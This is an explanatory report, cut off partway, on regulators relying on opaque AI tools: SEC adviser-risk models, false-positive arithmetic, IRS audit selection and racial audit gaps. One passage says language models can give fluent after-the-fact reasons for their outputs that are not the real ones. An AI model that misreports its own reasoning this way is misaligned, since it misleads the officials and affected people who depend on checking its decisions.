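# Public regulators' reliance on AI tools whose inputs and reasoning they cannot inspect

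## Tools that regulators cannot inspect

Tax authorities, securities regulators, competition authorities, benefit agencies and police forces use AI tools to help find people and firms that have broken the law. Some tools rank everyone on a register by how likely each is to be a violator. Others match faces, scan documents and websites, or search records for odd patterns. The UK's competition regulator runs a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool that scans public tender data for signs of a cartel, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026).

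Many of the officials who act on these outputs cannot examine the tool that produced them. They may not know what data its makers used or why it picked one firm over another. Such a tool is opaque to its user, even if its makers understand it well. This problem affects every kind of enforcement body, meaning any public authority that detects, investigates or penalises breaches of the law.

Government use of AI is widespread, at least in the United States. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) surveyed 142 federal departments and agencies and found that 45% had experimented with AI, with 157 uses in all. About two years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted more than 1,200 current and planned uses (Karanicolas, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*). Both totals cover all kinds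 of government work, not just enforcement.

### From selection to penalty

Karanicolas counts detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the law as part of enforcement. AI tools are easier to judge if we divide this work slightly further, into four stages: choosing targets, investigating them, deciding whether they broke the law, and penalising them.

An error does more harm at each stage. A firm that officials wrongly list as a candidate for investigation may never find out, but if they investigate, it has to pay for lawyers and staff time. An opening request from examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring in tens of thousands of pages, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investment managers. A wrong decision puts it on record that someone broke the law when they did not. A wrong penalty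 takes away money, a licence or a benefit, which the person may have to do without during an appeal. Fewer people are also left to catch a later error, because an investigator and a decision-maker can stop a mistake in selection before it leads to a penalty, while only an appeal can correct a mistake in the penalty itself.

US law is roughly similar. Officials who deny a benefit or make a decision that affects someone's rights must generally explain why. But courts mostly do not review officials' choice of whom to pursue, under a doctrine that Engstrom and colleagues trace to the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*. The reason is that no agency has the money to pursue every violator, so agencies need discretion.

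Later stages cannot correct one kind of selection error. When a tool passes over a real violator, nobody investigates, so there is no file in which a colleague or judge could find the mistake.

### What a flag is worth

A tool can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the firms it flags. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000,000 firms, of which 1%, or 10,000, are breaking the law. Its tool correctly flags 90% of the violators, or 9,000 firms, and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 law-abiding firms, or 49,500. Of the 58,500 firms flagged, 15.4% are violators.

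The general rule is short. Write *p* for the share of firms in violation, *c* for the share of violators the tool catches and *f* for the share of innocent firms it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When violations are rare, (1 − *p*) is close to 1 and *p* is small, so the result depends mostly on *f*. A few variations on the same million firms show this.

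| Firms in violation | Violators caught | Innocent firms flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 59,500 | 16.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 18,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% |

Catching every violator barely raises the chance that a flag is correct. Cutting the share of compliant cases wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% triples that chance. If the offence is ten times rarer than the regulator supposed, the list of flagged cases is close to worthless, even though the tool is unchanged.

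If 15.4% of flagged firms are violators, the tool can be a sensible way to choose which firms to investigate, but penalising firms on the strength of a flag alone is indefensible. A regulator that can examine 5,000 firms a year would find about 50 violators if it chose firms at random and about 770 if it chose them from the flagged list. The innocent firms it examined would suffer an inconvenience. If it instead sent a penalty notice to every flagged firm, it would penalise 49,500 innocent firms, more than five for each violator.

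An official who can sort the 9,000 from the 49,500 separates the two uses. Karanicolas warns that a human in the loop is not a satisfactory safeguard by itself, because human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Another is that an official who sees only a flag has nothing to review.

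### Why officials cannot see inside

Sometimes regulators cannot inspect a tool because an outside company built it or runs it. These vendors often treat a tool's workings as a trade secret and may withhold them even from the government that pays for it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has bought facial recognition from companies that guard their designs closely. When it tested iris scanners and some of them failed, CBP admitted in an internal report that it could not establish the cause because the technology was proprietary. Engstrom and colleagues found that admission, but they also found that agency staff had built 53% of the AI uses they profiled, so this obstacle is common but not universal.

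Model complexity can also prevent inspection, even when an agency owns the tool. An agency can have all the code and data and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular firm its score, because the score results from thousands of small interacting calculations. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises guidance from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, on supervising AI inside financial firms. According to the guidance, complexity can limit a firm's ability to spot unintended behaviour and to diagnose what caused an incident. IOSCO had banks and brokers in mind, but a regulator with a complex model of its own faces the same difficulty.

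Language models, the systems behind chatbots, pose a subtler problem because they will give reasons to anyone who asks. When an official asks why a model marked a complaint as serious, it generates an explanation the same way it generated the mark, one piece of text at a time, each following from what came before. Nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason is the real one, and it may only resemble the reasons people give. IOSCO warns in its guidance that generative AI can produce output that is convincing and wrong, and an official has no obvious way to tell from the wording alone. In this respect a fluent reason may be worse than none, because an official who sees only a score at least knows that something is missing.

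All three obstacles concern a tool's reasoning, but its inputs can be opaque as well, both the data its makers built it on and the data about the person or firm it is assessing. A tool can have one kind of opacity without the other. CBP's Automated Targeting System rates all people and cargo that cross the US border. CBP has denied that it scores passengers by machine learning, and says that it compares their details with watchlists and known patterns of suspicious activity. The reasoning may therefore be a set of plain rules that an officer could read. But the programme CBP has been developing to improve the system draws on several government databases and on airline records of payments, seats, baggage and meal preferences. One wrong entry in any of them could change a rating, and an officer who sees only the rating has no way to find the error. By contrast, the SEC's model for ranking investment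 advisers uses inputs that anyone at the agency can read, but nobody can easily follow its reasoning.

### The SEC's model for ranking investment advisers

Investment advisers who manage more than $25 million must file Form ADV with the SEC every year. One part covers the adviser's business, owners, clients, employees and any disciplinary history. Another covers its services and fees, its conflicts of interest and the background of its key people. Much of this is free text, which can run to dozens of pages. Staff cannot read every filing closely, so the SEC built the Form ADV Fraud Predictor, which Engstrom and colleagues describe step by step, to identify which ones to read first.

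Software first converts the filings from PDF into blocks of text. A technique called latent Dirichlet allocation then finds topics in the text without anyone naming them in advance. Each topic is a set of words that tend to appear together, and each filing is represented as a list of the proportions of each topic it contains.

Those proportions go into a second model, a random forest, along with information that SEC staff have gathered in interviews and site visits. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. Each tree is built from a different random portion of the data. The SEC trained its forest on past advisers whom staff had referred to the agency's enforcement arm, and the forest sorts current advisers into high, medium and low priority. The high-priority filings go to the relevant staff, who decide what to do next, including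 whether to open a case.

The SEC wanted to predict fraud, but fraud is hard to observe, so it trained its model on past referrals instead. The model therefore flags advisers who resemble those staff have already found suspicious. If staff overlooked some kinds of fraud, the model will too, and retraining it on referrals that began with its own flags can reinforce the problem. Engstrom and colleagues point to predictive policing, where researchers have documented this loop. Police make arrests in the areas a model selects, and training on those arrests leads the model to select the same areas again.

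The SEC's insider-trading tools had a similar fault in their inputs. When SEC staff suspect something about a stock, they request trading records, known as bluesheets, from brokers. One of the tools, ARTEMIS, looks for unusual traders by comparing them with everyone in the records from past requests. Its baseline for normal trading therefore comes from stocks that had already raised suspicion, rather than from the market as a whole. In 2016 the SEC approved a plan for a complete record of US equity and options trading, an estimated 58 billion records a day, which would largely correct this.

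To test the adviser model, SEC technologists worked with enforcement staff in one regional office to check how often a flag led to a problem that an examination then confirmed. This estimates the share of flags that are right, which was 15.4% in the arithmetic above, but not how many violators the tool missed. The SEC also found that ATLAS, a second insider-trading tool, could predict all or nearly all proven past cases. That resembles the 90% in the same arithmetic, the share of violators flagged, but it counts only violators the SEC had already caught. Neither test was what Engstrom and colleagues call benchmarking, in which an agency sets aside a random sample of cases, has staff work through them by hand, and compares their results with the tool's.

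### Asking the model why

SEC technologists told Engstrom and colleagues that line-level enforcers were often unconvinced when the model labelled an adviser "high risk" based on dozens of pages. The enforcers wanted to know which part of the filing had triggered the label, and why. Because staff could choose whether to use the tools, the technologists had to persuade them, partly by making the tools' results explainable.

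One way to satisfy such a demand is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. For example, a scorecard might give an adviser two points for a disciplinary event, one for an undisclosed fee and one for a conflict of interest, and flag anyone with three points or more. An official could add up the points by hand and quickly spot any given by mistake. The scorecard may be less accurate than a forest, since it cannot capture as many patterns. Some scholars would deliberately weaken a tool's predictions to make it explainable.

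For the adviser model, the SEC's technologists instead supplied after-the-fact explanations, which use a second method to account for an opaque model's output. Each recommendation came with an explanation of the flag, including a rough measure of feature importance, which estimates how much each input contributed. This is clearly more useful than a bare label, but it is an approximation. The measure might rank an adviser's fee schedule first when the model responded to an unusual combination of fees, firm size and one topic in the text. An investigator who finds the fee schedule in order and closes the file has then dropped the case for a reason that has little to do with the flag.

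ATLAS falls between the two. SEC staff used their knowledge of insider trading to define about half a dozen inputs by hand, each with an intuitive meaning. A statistical model then learned the trading pattern of people who lost money, and treated as suspicious those who made money and did not fit that pattern. An investigator can understand every input and the idea behind the comparison, even if the exact boundary between normal and suspicious is hard to put into words.

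Keeping a tool's workings from the public can be reasonable, because an adviser who knew how the Form ADV model worked could evade it by adding or leaving out key phrases. Engstrom and colleagues expect that large firms with computer scientists on staff would do this better than small firms, so enforcement would shift towards small firms. This is a reason to keep the workings from the people the SEC regulates, but not from the SEC's own staff.

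Engstrom and colleagues also argue, in a point critics tend to skip, that AI tools could make enforcement more transparent overall. The alternative is the scattered judgement of hundreds of individual enforcers, which nobody can inspect either. A model at least records an agency's priorities in one place, where a supervisor or a court could examine them. The argument seems right for a tool that someone inside the agency can read and test, but much more doubtful for one whose workings a vendor keeps secret.

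### What financial supervisors use in 2026

The adviser model described here reflects an earlier period of AI use. Engstrom and colleagues published their account in February 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They rated only 12% of the uses they found as clearly high in technical sophistication, and the SEC's word-sorting and random forests belong to an older generation of machine learning.

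Some tools from that generation are still in use. The SEC's most recent public list of its AI uses, from 2025, includes a tool in service since 2015 that analyses data "to predict entities with certain risk characteristics". Proskauer quotes the entry but does not identify the tool further. It could be the adviser model, but the description would fit many others. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* treats ARTEMIS as a current programme.

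The SEC's newer plans are for a different kind of tool. It set up an AI task force in August 2025, according to a web page it last reviewed in October 2026 (SEC, 2024). The page refers to AI as "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), the federal government now uses that term for all artificial intelligence under Executive Order 14434, regardless of how powerful it is. In the 2025 list, Proskauer found several tools that the SEC had not yet deployed: one to summarise public websites and answer questions about them, an assistant for reviewing examiners' notes, and one to search and summarise information across several systems for early research in examinations and enforcement matters. The SEC's examination priorities for 2027, published in October 2026, also describe a projection model meant to help it allocate examiners' effort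 by risk. Proskauer reads this as a move from tools that flag risks towards tools that staff would use during the examination itself. If so, AI at the SEC is moving from the first stage of enforcement into the second, and from models that output a score to models that output text.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, uses AI across a wider range of work. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October 2026 that FINRA used AI in dozens of areas, from market surveillance to inspecting firms' advertising videos and summarising thousands of complaints, as IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports. Summarising a complaint involves choosing what to include, and officials may never read what the model leaves out. Randich warned the firms FINRA oversees that it is "very easy to let the model get away from you", a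 warning that applies equally to FINRA.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has announced that it wants to become an "agentic regulator", an ambition that Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). AI agents carry out a chain of steps by themselves instead of answering one question at a time. According to National Law Review's account of the speech, a "first responder" agent will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, and other tools will help oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under the FCA's anti-money-laundering remit in 2028. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was more tentative earlier, when he spoke in the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* of "exploring" such an agent to process a billion rows of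 data a day, alongside supervisors' judgement.

The important detail is how much human judgement remains, and IOSCO's guidance on firms offers a useful scale. At the first level, a person can use or ignore the tool's output. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth, it acts with no person involved. The SEC's adviser model sat at the cautious end. Rathi's phrase would fit either of the middle levels, which differ a great deal. At the third level, staff watching 9,000 firms and receiving a stream of alerts can soon stop objecting at all.

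India shows how quickly a sanction can follow a flag. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) search trading data and social media with AI tools, including one that SEBI built itself and began to deploy in 2021. In August 2026 SEBI took enforcement action against a unit of the bank JPMorgan Chase six days after its surveillance systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction. Chakraborty and Bhatia's *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud* reports that an AI alert was among the factors behind the case, though its account of the timing rests on one unnamed source. SEBI has since lifted the trading ban, after impounding the alleged gains, and its investigation continues. Imposing a sanction this quickly, before the investigation has finished, leaves little time to ask what lay behind the alert, though none of this shows that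 the alert was wrong.

In Asianet Newsable's *SEBI using AI for real-time insider trading detection, says Chairman*, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, compares AI with the spreadsheets his staff used before. The two serve a similar purpose, but anyone who doubts a figure in a spreadsheet can click on the cell and read the formula, and AI can't be inspected that way.

### Four problems for enforcement bodies

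An enforcement body that checks only the cases its tool selects may never learn which kinds of violation or which places the tool misses, unless it also checks some cases at random. Officials who see a score but not the records that went into it may not catch faulty data about a person. If that person goes to court, the body may lose because it can give the judge no reasons beyond the score. Somebody must also have a duty to make sure that the tool works, but a vendor, an agency and a legislature can easily leave this to one another. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that commissioned both Engstrom's and Karanicolas's studies, has issued a recommendation on this issue.

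## US tax audit selection

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, can find out what its selection tools miss more easily than most enforcement bodies can, because each year it audits a random sample of taxpayers, whether or not their returns look wrong. These audits show how common errors are among people the tools would have passed over, and the IRS uses the results to build some of the tools.

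The IRS needs this check because it audits so few returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team from several universities, the IRS and the Treasury, reports that the IRS carried out ordinary audits of about 780,000 of the 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014, or one in 190. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports the IRS's estimate that taxpayers failed to pay $496 billion a year on time between 2014 and 2016, about 15% of what they owed.

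### How the IRS picks returns

About 98% of audits for 2014 were operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax and usually cover a few items on a return. The rest were research audits under the National Research Program. For these, the IRS groups returns by income and credits claimed and draws a random sample from each group. Examiners check each sampled return almost line by line, and the IRS weights the results to represent all filers.

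The IRS chooses operational audits in many ways and keeps the details secret so that taxpayers cannot arrange their returns to avoid selection. One tool, the Discriminant Function system (DIF), weights each item on a return and adds the results into a risk score. The IRS sets the weights so that the score separates returns likely to need a significant correction from the others, and a high score raises the chance of an audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS fits this model to research audits, not operational ones. DIF therefore avoids the feedback loop described earlier for the SEC's adviser model.

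Another tool, the Dependent Database, picks about three-quarters of the audited returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers and pays more to those with children. The database combines rules and risk scores, using the return and custody, birth and prison records. No examiner reviews its choices. The IRS then usually asks the taxpayer by mail for proof, and in about two-thirds of EITC audits it holds the refund until the audit ends. Someone who does not reply generally loses the credit, so a flag from this tool can cost a taxpayer money before any official has looked closely at the case.

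### What an agency cannot learn from its own cases

Suppose an agency oversees two sectors, A and B, and can carry out 500 audits a year. It finds violations in 10% of its audits in A and believes that only 5% of firms in B break the rules, so it audits only firms in A and finds about 50 violators. But 20% of firms in B actually break the rules, so 500 audits there would have found about 100.

The agency never learns this. After ten years it has records of 5,000 audits, all in A, which found about 500 violations. A model trained on those records would have no violators in B to learn from. The agency's results also look fine, because its audits in A find violations twice as often as it thinks audits in B would.

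Now suppose the agency moves 50 of its audits to B and picks the firms there at random. It finds about 45 violators in A and 10 in B, more in total than before. If B's true rate were 5%, as the agency believed, the chance of finding ten or more violators in 50 audits would be about 1 in 6,000, so the agency has good reason to abandon that belief and move more audits to B the next year. Had the belief been right, the agency would have found two or three fewer violators than before.

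Fifty audits are enough here only because the error is so large. If B's true rate were 8%, they would find about four violators, and a 5% rate would produce four or more nearly a quarter of the time. The firms must also be chosen at random. If inspectors chose them from tip-offs, ten violations would mostly reflect the quality of the tip-offs and reveal little about the sector.

Engstrom, Ho and their colleagues propose benchmarking a tool against staff's own work on random cases, which is a more general form of this check. An agency can do this without the tool's code or training data, so it works even when the vendor keeps them secret. Staff should not see the tool's answer first, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it. The comparison is only as good as the human work. A thorough tax audit establishes most of the facts, but an official who reads a filing and finds it suspicious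 is giving a second opinion, which may also be wrong.

### Race and audit rates

The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, and its selection tools do not use it, so the agency could not readily tell whether it audited one racial group at a higher rate than others. Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood (a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people). They looked up how common each was among Black people and among everyone else, then combined these frequencies using Bayes' rule.

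For example, suppose that 12% of people are Black, and that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood twice as common. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by two, three and two gives 144 to 88, or a 62% probability that the taxpayer is Black. This assumes that name and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The researchers accept that this is probably false, but they got similar results from neighbourhood alone.

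They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first, a weighted average, counts the taxpayer in the example as 0.62 of a Black taxpayer and 0.38 of a non-Black one. It tends to understate the gap because it mixes the two groups. The second, a regression, fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises, and takes the difference between the two ends of the line. It tends to overstate the gap because people with a high estimated probability may also be poorer, and the IRS audits some lower-income groups more. The researchers checked these tendencies by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list race. Both errors ran in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

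In a study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Elzayn and colleagues estimated audit rates for 2014 using a weighted average and a regression. The weighted average gave a rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

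Much of the gap arises among taxpayers who claim the EITC. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, and this difference accounts for some 70% of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Other ways of dividing the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Another fifth or so of the gap in the main breakdown arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more often, at 1.45% compared with 0.31% for everyone else.

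Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but this does not explain the difference in audit rates. The researchers found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

### Choosing what the model predicts

Researchers usually have no data on the people a model did not select, which makes it hard to tell whether a different model would have chosen better. The research audits provide this data by recording errors on returns that were not selected for looking suspicious. Elzayn and colleagues used research audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate different ways to choose EITC returns, keeping the share of claimants audited at 1.45%.

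Some simulated models were designed to find the most underreported tax, whether from hidden income, false deductions or false credits. Others targeted only overclaimed refundable credits, such as the EITC, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. For each target, the researchers also simulated a perfect selector that used the true amount on every return. No agency could build one, but simulating it separates the effect of the target from that of prediction errors.

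| How EITC returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

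The disparity reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax. A credit's maximum value limits how much a person can overclaim, but a person can hide any amount of income. The largest total errors come from business owners who hide enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Credit overclaims more often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. These errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, and the researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since a taxpayer may be unable to claim the child of an unmarried partner they live with.

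The IRS's published description of the Dependent Database and the database's results both match a target of credit overclaims. That target is a policy choice. The researchers point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other underreporting. The choice is easy to miss because a model can predict its target accurately even if officials never ask whether the target is the right one.

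Cost is the best argument for the existing target. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The switch would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make EITC audits cost almost ten times as much. The extra underreporting found would far exceed the extra cost, but examiners are scarce, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

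The target explains only part of the disparity. The actual gap among claimants was 1.96 percentage points, while a perfect selector of credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 points. Poor inputs may account for part of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to help check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns are substantially more likely to lack information about the father. If a father is missing from the certificate, the IRS cannot use it to confirm his claim, even when he is entitled to the credit. The researchers found these patterns with privileged access to IRS data, but they treat their evidence on prediction errors as suggestive because confidentiality rules limited what they could publish about the actual model.

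### Collecting revenue and learning at the same time

Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones, so a tax authority has to decide how many it can afford. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tried to design one set of audits that would serve the purposes of both. In their method, adaptive bin sampling, a model first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would produce. The agency may automatically audit a few of the returns with the highest predictions. It then sorts returns into bins by predicted amount and fills the remaining audit places by lottery. Returns in high-value bins have better odds, but every return has some chance of being picked.

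A lottery with unequal odds produces a distorted sample, but an agency that knows the odds can correct for this by dividing each audit result by that return's chance of selection. Suppose the agency audits 50 of 100 high-risk returns and 45 of 900 low-risk returns. Each high-risk audit represents two returns, and each low-risk audit represents twenty. If the audits find an average of $1,000 on high-risk returns and $100 on low-risk ones, the estimated total is 50 × $1,000 × 2 plus 45 × $100 × 20, or $190,000. That is $190 per return, whereas a simple average of the 95 audits would be about $574, roughly three times as high.

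The researchers tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, the program could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using up to 500 items of information about each. It learned the results a year later. The researchers compared the method with random selection, a "greedy" rule that always takes the returns with the highest predictions, and a mostly greedy rule that picks some returns at random.

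| Method | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, most revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

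Adaptive bins found over three times as much tax as random selection. They found about as much as the greedy rules, with any differences within the margin of error. Their estimates of average underreporting were also nearly unbiased, meaning they were close to correct on average across repeated runs.

The spread figures are less encouraging. In the example above, one low-risk return with a surprise error of $5,000 would add $100,000 to the estimated total, because it stands for twenty returns. With 600 audits a year, the unbiased method is the least accurate of the three. Combining bias and spread in the usual way gives a typical error of about 31% for the unbiased adaptive version with the most revenue, 19% for the greedy rule and 10% for the greedy rule with some random picks.

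Henderson and colleagues still prefer the method because many public bodies cannot accept an estimate with no guarantee against bias. The spread of the estimates also shrinks as the number of audits grows, and an agency can calculate it and publish it with the estimate. An agency that relies on a greedy rule may not know the size or direction of the resulting bias unless it also runs random audits. The case for the method is good for an agency with thousands of audits a year, but one with a few hundred may do better with a mostly greedy rule that selects a share of audits at random.

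The test was also limited because its pool of returns was a random sample, which made it more varied than a real agency's caseload might be. The researchers warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population.

### The cost to compliant taxpayers

In the simulation, 53.1% of random audits found less than $200, which the researchers counted as no change. Research audits are also the most demanding kind, because the examiner reviews almost the whole return. Critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that taxpayers can become less compliant after an audit that finds nothing.

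The number of people affected is small, however. Until 2015 the IRS usually carried out about 14,000 research audits a year, and at that number a 53.1% rate means about 7,400 compliant taxpayers. The IRS carries out far more operational audits, and many of those also find nothing. If research data improved selection enough to cut the no-change rate on 780,000 operational audits by one percentage point, 7,800 fewer people would be audited needlessly. Operational audits are usually much shorter, so the gain would have to be somewhat larger to offset the burden of the research audits. But it could recur each year, and the research also shows where underreporting is going undetected.

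Random audits also spread the burden across all taxpayers. Mistakes by the Dependent Database fall mostly on low-income parents, who may struggle to find the documents or expert help they need while the IRS holds their refund. An agency could reduce the burden of random audits by limiting some of them to a few items, although it would then learn nothing about the rest of the return.

Even in thorough random audits, examiners miss some errors. The IRS adjusts its research results for the errors they probably missed, and GAO reports that the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Examiners have particular trouble with partnerships and offshore accounts. A model trained on research audits will therefore be weakest at finding the evasion that is hardest for examiners to detect, much of it by wealthy people.

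### How AI came to choose the research sample

The research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to 14,200 in 2015 and 3,400 in 2016, a cut that the IRS attributed to declining resources. For tax year 2019, the agency began piloting a method in which AI models help choose the sample. It drew 4,000 returns with the traditional method and 4,000 with the new one, and has used only the new method since.

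The models predict how likely each return is to contain an error and how much tax is at stake. The IRS then draws two samples. For the first, it groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then picks 1,500 at random from within the groups, so that every return has some chance of selection. For the second, it picks 2,500 of the remaining returns with a high predicted tax change. It skipped the second sample for 2020 because of a pandemic backlog and audited only 1,500 returns that year, about one in 100,000.

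Like the method of Henderson and colleagues, the new design combines random selection with targeting, and it should pick up new kinds of evasion sooner than the old one. IRS officials acknowledged to GAO that the smaller sample makes the overall estimate of the tax gap less certain and provides less information about particular groups. The old sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, and the new one includes fewer than 500. If a quarter of such returns contained errors, a simple random sample of 2,500 would measure that share to within about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 3.8. Elzayn and colleagues relied on the sampled EITC returns, so a repeat of their study on recent years would be much less precise.

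GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting the models. No set of documents contained everything an analyst needed to run or update them. The drafts did not record officials' final design choices or how they had set the risk levels used to sort returns, and some documents contradicted others. Officials said the documentation was incomplete partly because the project was a pilot, even though the IRS had already dropped the traditional method. GAO also found no plan to evaluate the new method and no performance targets.

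These gaps matter more for a research sample than for an ordinary selection tool. When returns are randomly sampled with unequal odds, the agency must know those odds to weight the results correctly, and the odds depend on how the models sorted the returns. An analyst who cannot reconstruct the sorting cannot be sure that the estimate is right. The IRS could then have a flawed measure of its own enforcement gap and no other measure good enough to reveal the flaw.

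### The IRS in 2025 and 2026

The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, and the web page for *Tax Gap* tracks its progress. By August 2025 the IRS had completed three, by documenting its choice of model, its risk levels, how it splits the data and the factors that should prompt an update. It had also drafted part of an evaluation plan, which compares the actual and predicted numbers of audits that find nothing. But in May 2025 officials said that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

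The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for designing the research sample and estimating the tax gap lost 63 people who had worked on AI. The agency's internal list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, of which 77 were still in development. IRS officials told GAO that they planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills they would need.

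GAO found that the list omitted several AI tools that officials said the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency. The IRS adopted a new AI governance policy in February 2026, but officials cannot apply it to tools they do not know the agency has.

Some of the newer tools come from outside companies. *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough*, a polemical newsletter piece by Klippenstein based on documents he obtained, describes a custom "Selection and Analytic Platform" built on software from the data company Palantir. The piece does not show how much of the platform IRS staff can inspect. If they cannot see how it ranks cases, the IRS would have the same problem that border officials had with their iris scanners, and random audits would be one of the few ways to test the platform.

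In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS did not consistently track its data-quality checks for high-impact AI models (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). By then the agency had hundreds of uses for AI, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). Without good records of data checks, nobody can tell whether staff looked for problems such as the missing fathers on birth certificates, which makes those problems harder to catch.

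Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that an IRS official in November described a pilot of an AI agent that would take over "rote" tasks once the agency has flagged a possible fraud case. The agent could shorten the wait for people whose refunds the IRS is holding. It could also speed up the processing of cases flagged by mistake, unless staff check the reason for the flag before the agent starts work.

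## The Michelin antitrust inspection

In January 2024 the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, searched the premises of Michelin and several other tyre makers on suspicion of price coordination. Its staff had picked out the industry by running a word search over transcripts of companies' earnings calls, and had checked the result by reading the tyre makers' calls themselves before the inspection. Michelin sued, and in July 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the inspection for one period and annulled it for an earlier one.

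On an earnings call, a listed company's managers present its results and answer questions from investment analysts, and competitors can listen. The Commission suspected the tyre makers of price signalling, which means using public statements to tell rivals about future prices so that everyone can price alike. Suppose the cost of rubber falls and two tyre makers each consider cutting prices to win customers. If one tells analysts that it will hold its prices, the other can hold too with less fear of losing business. Customers then pay more, though the companies never met. But managers might say the same thing purely for investors, who want to know whether profits will last, and a transcript does not show which audience they had in mind.

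### How the Commission searched the calls

Most of the Commission's past inspections relied on evidence from companies that reported their own cartels to avoid or reduce a fine, according to *EU General Court Restricts Scope of Dawn Raids*, a briefing by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Applications for such leniency have fallen notably in recent years, so the Commission has had to look for more cases itself.

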